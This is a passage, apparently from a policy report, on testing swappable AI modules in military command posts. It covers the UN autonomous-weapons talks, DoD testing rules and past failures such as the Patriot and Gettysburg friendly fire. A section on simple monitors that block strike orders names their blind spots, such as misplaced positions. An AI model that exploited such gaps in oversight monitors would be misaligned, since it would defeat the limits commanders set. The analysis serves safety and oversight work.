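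SAPIENT standardises the messages and leaves the intelligence inside each module to its maker, so a module can conform and still be inaccurate. Plugging in a module does not test its declared capabilities. The standard also doesn't specify who may approve a swap or what evidence they need, so those questions are left to rules like JSP 936.

Sending less data to the command post can weaken human control. If the post receives only "launcher, 0.87", the officer has no picture to compare with the label. An army that wants the officer to be able to disagree with the module must also send images to the screen, at least for tracks that may become targets.

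Because a new module has to register, an army could build a simple safeguard into the command post, which would keep the module's detections off the targeting list until someone with authority had accepted that version. The officer would then learn about a swap before acting on the new module's results.

### The UN talks and changes after approval

The UN expert group had from 2024 to 2026 to agree on elements of a possible "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group worked by consensus, so any state could block the result.

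Two clauses in the December 2025 draft dealt with later changes. One was the clause on reviewing significant modifications. The other said that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. Together they covered an engineer who installs module B and a module that changes itself. Both clauses used "should", which is weaker than "must", and applied only to autonomous weapons. They would not cover a swap on the brigade's own drone, because an officer selects its targets.

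The draft defined such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That wording fits separately bought modules that together select and engage a target, a combination the Pentagon can miss when it considers products one at a time.

Delegations argued over the modification clause in the group's last week. Pakistan welcomed it and said that such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph, apparently the same one, arguing that a legal review already covers those circumstances. Russia may be right about governments that review their modified weapons conscientiously, but the clause would make a difference for those that review only "new" ones.

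On 3 September the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft that used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" carried "unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript. It is hard to see why "material" is clearer, but his objection also raises a problem for Directive 3000.09, whose rule on modified weapons depends on the word "substantially". That afternoon, Peru told the meeting that it attached particular importance to keeping legal reviews in the text, including for substantive modifications to existing systems.

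The paragraph on legal reviews was still in the text on the final day. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it understood the paragraph to mean that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Under Turkey's position, an ally would have little information for checking a Turkish module before connecting it to a shared command system.

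The chair also recorded two understandings that day that are relevant to swaps, both in the United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had declined proposals to base it on intended purpose. Under this reading, a pairing module with an automatic mode falls under the definition even if the army orders the brigade to leave that mode off. The American directive is ambiguous on that point. The second understanding matches the American distinction between a specific group of targets, which people must determine themselves, and a class of target.

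EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair then presented it to the committee preparing November's review conference, where the convention's members would decide what to do next. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that further discussion would not settle the open issues. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

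The conference did not produce that mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. States agreed to more talks, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the watered-down agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. For now, an army that swaps a module is bound by Article 36 if its state has joined the protocol, and otherwise mainly by whatever review its government requires.

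## Can an AI module be tested once and then trusted in any system?

Some test results for an AI module can be reused when it is installed in another system, but not the ones that matter most to the officer. Lawyers, senior officials and programme offices all rely on test results when they decide whether a swap is acceptable. Modularity is meant to make those results reusable, so that the army could test vendor B's recognition module once and any command post with the right slot could then install it.

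Conformance results carry over to any command post that uses the same interface standard, but they prove very little. A recognition module that labelled every image "launcher, 0.99" would still conform, because it would send a valid track number, label, confidence and time. The only way to find out whether the command post works is to run it with the new module installed.

### Counting the trials

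With three vendors for each of its six slots, the brigade could assemble 3⁶ = 729 different command posts. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that a given one makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 1,000. As with the recogniser's false launchers, this takes about 3,000 error-free trials, because *n* independent trials without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*. If one error occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,740. Testing all 729 command posts would take 729 × 3,000, or about 2.19 million, error-free trials.

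Whether that is feasible depends on what counts as a trial. If a computer can replay a recorded case in a tenth of a second, it will finish all the trials in two and a half days. If an officer has to study a screen for two minutes per trial, the work takes 72,900 hours, or about 36 years for one person working full time. The number of command posts is therefore manageable for automated testing but too large for tests of human control.

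No army would use all 729. A brigade that settles on one configuration needs 3,000 trials, or 39,000 if it also wants to be ready for any of the twelve possible single swaps. When a vendor replaces one module with a new version, the old results no longer apply to the 3⁵ = 243 command posts that include that module.

Testers can run fewer tests by using combinatorial testing, one of the techniques listed in the Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The simplest kind is pairwise testing, which runs every module at least once with every module from every other slot. Six slots form 15 pairs of slots, and with three modules per slot, each pair of slots allows nine pairs of modules, so there are 135 pairs of modules to test. Each command post covers 15 of these pairs, and twelve well-chosen command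 posts can cover them all.

| What the testers cover | Command posts | Trials at 3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One command post | 1 | 3,000 |
| Every pair of modules | 12 | 36,000 |
| One command post and all its single swaps | 13 | 39,000 |
| Every group of three modules | 33 | 99,000 |
| Everything | 729 | 2,187,000 |

Testing modules in pairs is a worthwhile trade-off for ordinary software. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reviewed failures in several kinds of conventional software and found that one or two conditions could trigger most of them. But twelve command posts can contain at most 240 of the 540 possible groups of three modules, leaving at least 300 that never run together.

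Suppose recogniser B is too confident about half-hidden vehicles, ranking module C puts confident tracks first, and pairing module A speeds up any strike on the top track. With a different recogniser, the top track would usually deserve its place. A different ranking module would move the doubtful track down the list, and a different pairing module would give the officer time to look at it. The officer gets a doubtful target and very little time only when all three modules run together, so a pairwise test could easily miss the problem.

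### Why separate tests of learned modules don't add up

Testing would take far fewer trials if testers could test each module alone and combine the results. Testing 18 modules 3,000 times each would take 54,000 trials and cover all 729 command posts. If every module erred in fewer than one case in 1,000, a command post with six of them would err in fewer than six in 1,000.

That sum assumes that each module receives the same kind of input in service as in its test, and that the command post fails only when one of its modules fails. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-specified radio or power supply, but modules that learn from data often violate both because they also learn patterns specific to the source of that data.

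Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything" in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In one of their examples, engineers train a model to correct another model's errors. Improving the original model can then make the whole system worse.

This could happen to the brigade without anybody intending it. Suppose recogniser A often mistakes farm trucks for launchers, and the ranking module, trained on A's output, has learned to rank tracks labelled as launchers lower. Recogniser B doesn't make that mistake, but the ranking module still ranks those tracks lower, so a real launcher drops from second place to ninth. The officer now sees the launcher too late, even though B is the better recogniser and the ranking module hasn't changed.

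#### Confidence scores

The ranking module's output also depends on what the recogniser's confidence scores mean. A score of 0.87 can mean different things from two vendors that use the same 0 to 1 scale, and a single vendor's score can change meaning just because the brigade moves.

Suppose a recogniser finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In a valley with 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, it flags 90 launchers and nine other vehicles, so about 91% of its alarms are correct. In the next valley, only five of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The module flags four or five of them and about ten other vehicles, so only about 31% of its alarms are correct. It recognises vehicles as well as it did before, but an officer who learned to trust its alarms in the first valley will trust them too much in the second.

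Engineers can adjust the scores using a sample of labelled images from the new area, which often works well. But they need the images first, and they have to repeat the adjustment when the area or the module changes.

#### Equal scores, different models

Two modules with the same test score may not be interchangeable, even on average. For their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same models, changing only details such as the random starting point. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test data but differed much more on harder tests, such as photographs that the researchers had made coarse and blocky. Models that detect eye disease in retinal scans also performed differently from one another when the scans came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

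So the brigade can't tell from a score of 95% which of many possible models it has bought. The Pentagon's manual requires test planners to consider that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform. A recogniser that runs on a server in the command post may therefore need new tests before it runs on the drone's smaller computer, even if the vendor sells both versions as the same product.

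Later research extends the problem to systems built from language models, as the brigade's text assistant would be. In the 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which several AI agents divide up a task, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. One group consisted of failures between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it or withholding information the other needed. Testing each agent alone would not reveal these failures.

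The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommended that the Pentagon keep revising its measures during development. CNAS (2025) wrote that technical measures of a module "may not correlate directly to operational performance". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* concedes that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and that the methods and tools for it are still emerging.

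### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 contains the main American rules on testing a weapon after its software changes. It applies whichever purchasing route a programme uses, and whether or not senior test officials oversee it. It also covers the brigade's drone, even though the drone is exempt from senior review.

In initial operational testing, testers first try a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. Afterward, the director of operational test and evaluation can order tests of each new or revised operating state, or of the whole system if it can move between states in a new way. Under Section 3, the Department of Defense also requires testers to check that each change has not degraded any critical safety feature, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. It also requires the armed service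 that owns the weapon to keep watching for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests.

These rules work well for a pairing module with a new automatic mode, because the mode is clearly a new operating state.

They work less well for vendor B's recogniser. The officer can still cancel a strike and the drone still stays within its geographical limits, so the obvious safety features are intact. The command post also has the same modes. But B may report ten times as many false launchers. The directive doesn't define "critical safety feature", so it is unclear whether accurate recognition is one.

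Much also depends on the definition of an operating state, "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". An engineer could reasonably include each module's version in that status, so that every swap would create a revised state that may need its own tests. A programme manager could also reasonably count only modes such as "officer approves" and "automatic", in which case B creates no new state. Another clause supports the stricter reading because it requires the services to carry out rigorous and realistic testing of "any changes" after initial operational testing. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough for a given swap. The director has the authority to decide that, so the size and expertise of the director's office matter.

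### The testing manuals

The manual on operational tests of AI has been in effect since December 2024 and covers systems with AI models whether or not they are weapons. A ranking module on a command-post server therefore isn't exempt just because nobody classes it as part of a weapon.

Testing an AI module once is not enough to trust it in every system. The Department of Defense notes that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the surrounding system and operating conditions. Test plans therefore have to consider each model and the combined results of all the models in a system. Testers must also evaluate how a model interacts with other components and with the people who use it, including whether users can predict its actions and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

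The manual separates the data used to build a model from the data used to test it. Developers use training data to teach the model and validation data to tune it, and they share a test set with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other sets. This independent set should include unfamiliar situations and grow over time.

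A secret set of test images is a strong defence against a vendor that builds its module to pass the test, but it weakens with use. If vendor B submits twelve versions a year and learns each time whether it passed, B gradually finds out which changes help its module pass, even if it never sees the images. Frequent swaps weaken the test faster, so the testers have to keep collecting new images.

The programme manager must write down in advance which events after fielding will trigger new operational tests. Testers have to track versions of models and data, identify the regression tests that each retraining requires, and support going back to an earlier version. The manual lets each programme choose its own triggers, so one brigade's programme office might retest after any change of vendor, while another might wait until accuracy falls by five percentage points.

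The largest gap concerns the text assistant, because the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a vehicle recogniser usually does. It therefore has no procedures for the commercial language models that the White House wants agencies to adopt without delay.

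According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, before troops try a system. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which the Department of Defense (2025) issued that September, includes a section on Directive 3000.09. Guidebooks can help a conscientious programme office, but one in a hurry can set aside advice more easily than a requirement.

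### Repeating the old tests

The easiest remedy is a regression suite, a stored set of test cases that engineers rerun after every change. It identifies the images that the old module got right and the new one gets wrong, which engineers can miss when the average score improves.

A regression suite can show that the new module still handles the old cases, but it can show little about cases nobody has recorded. For some slots, the recordings also depend on what the old module did. Stored video from a drone, for example, shows only the places where the old route planner sent it. A new planner would choose other routes, and there are no images of what the camera would have seen along them. Engineers can fill the gap with a simulator, but then they also have to show that the simulator is realistic.

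### Stating what each module assumes

Engineers can also write a design contract for each slot, which is a technical document rather than a purchase agreement. It records what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs as long as the assumptions hold. Two neighbouring modules fit together if the guarantee of one satisfies the assumption of the next:

$$G_{\text{recognition}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{ranking}}$$

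For example, the recogniser's contract might guarantee an answer within two seconds and that no more than one in 100 other vehicles is mistaken for a launcher, provided each vehicle is at least 30 pixels long and the image was taken in daylight. If the ranking module is designed to receive an answer within one second, an engineer can spot the conflict on paper before anybody connects the two. With one agreed contract per slot, the army checks 18 modules against their contracts instead of checking 729 combinations.

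This is a real saving, and it makes vendors state conditions that their engineers might otherwise leave unwritten. But a learned module's guarantee is statistical, and its most important assumption, that the images resemble those in its tests, is very hard to express in a form that software can check. A new kind of camouflage, for example, is harder to specify than pixels or daylight. A contract also covers only the dependencies that somebody noticed. Nobody at the brigade would have written "assumes that the recogniser overrates farm trucks", because nobody knew that the ranking module had learned this assumption.

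### How civil aviation reuses modules

Airliners already carry computers that run software from several suppliers on shared hardware. In 2005 RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, published DO-297, which gives guidance on approving these systems in stages. Regulators can accept a hardware module, then an application that runs on it, then the integrated set of modules and applications, and finally its installation in a particular aircraft. Separate procedures cover changing a module and reusing one in another aircraft.

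A manufacturer that reuses an accepted module gets credit for the earlier work if the new use stays within the module's "usage domain", the declared conditions for which its developer has verified it. The manufacturer then does not have to repeat every test of the module alone, but it still has to test the integrated system and the installation.

DO-297 also relies on partitioning, which prevents one application from taking the memory or processor time that another needs. For example, a crash in a cabin display should not slow the flight controls. If the command post's system were partitioned too, the integrator could show once, rather than for each vendor's assistant, that a faulty text assistant can't freeze the officer's map.

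The army could copy much of this. A usage domain for recogniser B might specify vehicle types, terrain, cameras and weather, and a brigade outside that domain would know that B's results did not apply. However, aviation software normally has written requirements that define the correct output. An engineer can calculate what a fuel gauge should display, but no formula defines what a rocket launcher looks like from above. Partitioning stops modules from interfering with each other through shared hardware, but it doesn't stop a module from sending a valid message with wrong content. Several accidents with linked military systems began with such messages. Even in aviation, where modules are much more predictable, accepting each module does not replace testing the whole system.

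### Monitors that enforce limits

Another approach is to limit what AI modules can cause instead of trying to predict their behavior. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the principle in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller runs the system in normal operation, and a simple one that engineers have thoroughly checked takes over if the system approaches an unsafe condition.

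The brigade could put a small monitor between the pairing module and the armed drone. It would block a strike order if any of these were true:

- No officer has approved that track number.
- The target lies within 300 metres of the village.
- The approval is more than ten minutes old.

These rules need perhaps a few hundred lines of code, with no learned parts, so engineers can test them exhaustively or even prove them correct. The monitor works the same way whichever recogniser or ranking module produced the order, so its test results remain valid across all 729 command posts, provided that the messages keep their meaning. Of all the remedies, the monitor comes closest to a module that an army can test once and trust anywhere, and it protects the limits a commander has set better than any amount of testing of the other modules.

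A monitor can't tell whether the target is a launcher. If it could, it would be another recogniser, with the same kinds of faults. The monitor also relies on the data it receives, so if the fusion module places a vehicle 400 metres from its true position, the monitor may allow a strike inside the protected area. It can confirm that an officer pressed the approval button, but not that the officer had time to think first.

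The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. Refusing to launch a drone is usually safe, but refusing to fire at a missile heading for an inhabited base may be more dangerous than firing. Finally, the army has to keep the monitor out of the ordinary swap process. If vendors can replace it as easily as the modules it restrains, its earlier tests are no better evidence of safety than theirs.

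### Running the new module beside the old one

Before replacing recogniser A with B, the brigade can run both on the same live images for several weeks, with only A's labels reaching the officer. Testers learn how B behaves with the brigade's own cameras, terrain and enemy, and even a serious mistake by B harms nobody.

The method also helps testers choose which tracks to examine. If the modules disagree on 5% of 3,000 tracks, analysts can examine those 150 instead of all 3,000. The Pentagon's manual includes the same idea under the name differential testing, in which testers treat inconsistency between similar programs as a sign of a fault.

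Agreement between two modules is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Image recognisers may behave differently, but an army that buys modules from two vendors shouldn't assume that their errors are independent. Analysts should check a random sample of the tracks on which the modules agree.

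A parallel trial is also slow. If the brigade sees 40 new tracks a day, it takes 75 days to collect 3,000, and a vendor that updates monthly will have released two more versions by then. The trial cannot show how the officer will react to B, because the officer never sees B's labels. An officer who has learned how A tends to label tracks may misread B on the first day of real use, even if B did well in the trial.

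A sensible brigade would combine these methods. It could use the contract and the regression suite to reject bad modules quickly, run the remaining ones beside the old module, and then test the complete command post with officers, keeping the monitor in place throughout. Most of this needs no new technology, but it needs people with the time, data and authority to insist on the last and most expensive test.

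### Cuts to the office that oversees testing

Congress created the office of the director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 as an independent check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services carry out most of the tests. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and others on its oversight list, evaluates the results and reports to Congress. Under Section 3, the director also decides how thoroughly the services must test new operating states.

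On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support agility or efficiency and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected to save \$300 million a year.

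The order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some posts later returned, and the breakdown in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, adds up to 45 posts in January 2026. The group for cyber assessments went from ten posts to five and back up to nine, but the group for land warfare, which would naturally cover a brigade command post, fell from 19 to four and regained only one.

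The office also oversees fewer programmes, with 173 on its list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. Staff told the auditors that some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged, while the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others.

The order also ended all contractor support within seven days, and the office could ask for some of it back only after 60 days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). One of those contractors managed the office's central store of test data, and GAO found that staff lost access to it for about two months. Losing access is a serious weakness for module swaps, because a tester can't tell whether version 12 is worse than version 11 without the results for version 11. GAO suggested that the Pentagon might need its own data store.

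The Pentagon's case has some merit. The services have their own test organisations, a second layer of oversight takes time, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their forecast deserves some caution because they have an interest in a bigger office. Still, a specialist in naval weapons is poorly placed to decide whether a new recogniser has created a revised operating state in an army command post.

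Fast-track programmes get even less attention, although they are an obvious route for AI. In fiscal 2024 the office received \$10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Section 3 still requires the other programmes to test their changes, but this office doesn't have to check the work.

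Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the reorganisation had cut the office's budget by almost 80% (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The money Congress provided for operational testing fell by only about 4%, from \$348.7 million in fiscal 2025 to \$336.1 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The request for fiscal 2027 is \$112.4 million, two-thirds less than the year before, and the budget table gives no reason for the cut. Warren and Norcross point out that section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

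The testing workload is likely to grow in the meantime. New Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), and programmers who work faster with AI will deliver more versions to test. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's test policies. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Eight months later, Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

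The office has also removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is plausible, and more so than it was a few years ago. But the restriction also prevents engineers without a card from reading what went wrong in a weapon's last operational test, even if they are building a module for it.

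## What went wrong when earlier military systems were linked together?

Since 2003, American attempts to link military systems have led to friendly-fire deaths, the loss of a fighter jet, a capsized boat, and the cancellation of the largest purchase the Army had ever planned. Only the boat trials put one company's autonomy software on another company's vehicle, as a swap in an open architecture would, but investigators and researchers have studied the other cases in more depth. In all of them, the damage came from a combination of problems in one part, in the connections between parts, and among the people in charge.

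### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Each battery has a radar, missile launchers, and a control station where software classifies what the radar detects and a small crew watches the results. For the invasion of Iraq, the United States deployed up to 40 batteries and four allies deployed another 22. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

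The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that the Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But the batteries also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three crew members, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked another US fighter, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

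The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Britain's Ministry of Defence published more detail about its own aircraft, a Tornado, in a 2004 inquiry. The chain of events went roughly like this:

1. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification equipment had probably lost power without the crew's knowledge.
2. Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria for that label were broad because they had to fit many types of missile from around the world.
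3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor access to the wider picture of the airspace.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The American board identified three shortfalls across the incidents. One was in identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and waits for its transponder to return the right code. The version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had thoroughly fixed it.

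The links between systems also fell short. The board concluded that the forces were a long way from having Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships share their data and agree on which track was which aircraft. Commanders tended to assume they already did. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.

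The last problem was how crews operated Patriot. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. Such training encourages people to rely too much on automation, a habit psychologists have since measured in many experiments. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to study each target. But in 30 days the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

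Even a tiny error rate is dangerous in those conditions. If each of about 60 batteries had observed every flight, and the system had mistaken one friendly aircraft in a million for a missile, the expected number of mistakes would have been

$$41{,}000 \times 60 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.5$$

This overstates the number of chances for error, because no battery saw every flight, but the board also put the number in the millions. A test of 3,000 trials, like the error-free one described earlier for the brigade's command post, would almost certainly miss a fault that rare.

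The board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over a battery's major actions. That last change would require new software, displays and training. The American armed forces have since replaced Mode IV with Mode 5. The board also expected better connections from MEADS, a planned successor to Patriot, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy it. The Army instead developed IBCS, an open-architecture command system that lets a Patriot battery use data from other radars.

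The danger in the Patriot case came from a partial connection that many people thought was complete. With better links, the battery's crew might have learned from another radar that the supposed missile was a returning jet, so the case is as much an argument for linking systems as against it.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. Shortly after American jets struck Houthi targets, the Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 fighters as they returned to the carrier. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other.

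The ship relied on several connected systems to tell a friendly jet from a missile. Aegis, its combat system, combined radar data and controlled the weapons. The ship also had identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and Link 16, a data network shared by ships and aircraft. As Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains, a jet with Link 16 automatically broadcasts its position and identity. IFF and Link 16 could therefore each identify a friendly jet without the pilot speaking to anyone, but both had been unreliable for weeks.

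*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) and *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (TWZ) draw on the Navy's 152-page investigation, which supports the following sequence of events.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weeks before | Link 16 drops out repeatedly, and the IFF equipment shows old data or fails to match its replies to the shared radar picture |
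| Before the strike | The Gettysburg's crew takes no part in planning it, and the air-defence plan does not reach every unit |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches its jets |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
| During the jets' return | The cruiser's crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed, and labels the two jets "unknown" |
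| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The ship fires one missile at each jet |

Other sensors were little help. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, a military lawyer with the strike group noticed that the display marked the supposed missile as friendly. Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order that late could not have saved either jet.

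#### Equipment faults and human faults

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology and failed to raise concerns.

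There is good evidence of human error. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An official from the strike group told investigators that the group "never really got a chance to learn from the integration" because joint training had moved straight from one item to the next. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told them about the faulty IFF. It also reports that several pieces of data should still have shown them that the jets were friendly.

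But the equipment faults made those errors much easier to commit. Suppose one in ten aircraft approaching the ship is really a missile. If the IFF works, a missile never answers it, and a friendly jet fails to answer 1% of the time. When a contact does not answer, the odds that it is a missile rather than a jet are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 11$$

An operator should therefore be about 92% sure that the contact is a missile. If the IFF is broken, no reply ever appears, so the silence is not evidence and the probability stays at 10%. The screen looks the same in both cases. The new shift needed to know whether the IFF was working to interpret the silence, and they were wrong about it.

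The faults also extended beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board". TWZ reports that since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than \$55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending it to dozens of Navy units and commands.

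*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The human causes are real, but anyone who read only the summary would conclude that better training was the whole remedy. If an army explained an accident after a module swap this way, it could discipline the officer and leave the faulty connection in place.

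The captain left command in January 2025, after what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it has held the people involved accountable, but it has not published their names or any penalties.

### Drone boats off California, 2025

The Navy's drone-boat trials come closest to swapping modules in an open command system. They were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme begun in 2023 to acquire thousands of drones quickly. BlackSea Technologies built the five-metre Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), and L3Harris and Anduril each supplied software that could operate it. The Navy was therefore trying rival autonomy packages on one type of vehicle, as the Air Force later did with the YFQ-44A.

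#### Boats that stopped

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift and a hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore and finished at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected immediately.

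Anduril disputed the conclusion that its product was unsound. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said large integration events are the right place for faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It also said engineers had repaired the fault before testing resumed.

That is a fair defence of testing, because a fault does far less harm in a trial than in a war. But it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint about the company's advice, which matters because a trial is safe only if the people running it know what the software may do when it fails.

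#### The boat under tow

On 23 June, support boats were towing several GARCs out of a harbour in California. Their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. Katrina Manson describes what happened to one of them, which ran L3Harris software, in a passage from the book *Project Maven* that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints:

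1. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the boat's autonomy mode.
2. The mode came on. One of its rules was to keep 80 metres away from every other object.
3. The boat sped off to get away from the towboat, but the two were still tied together.
4. It swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water.
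5. The drone then turned and headed towards the captain, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat completed the rescue.

The incident took about three minutes, and the captain of the towboat had no way to take control of the drone. A Navy spokesperson gave a shorter account, consistent with this one, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, saying that an "inadvertent command" started the engine. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

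It is sensible to have an autonomous boat stay 80 metres from other objects at sea, and to tow it through a harbour. But if the tow rope is shorter than 80 metres, the boat can never satisfy the distance rule, and the rule becomes dangerous. A written design contract for the autonomy software could have included the assumption "the boat is not under tow", and an engineer could then have asked what would happen if it were towed.

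The Navy stopped the exercise for a safety review and introduced new procedures. Engineers added a physical button to the boats to block such accidental commands, and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These two changes were good repairs because they gave people beside the boat some of the information and control that only an operator on the dock had before. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons.

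#### The collision

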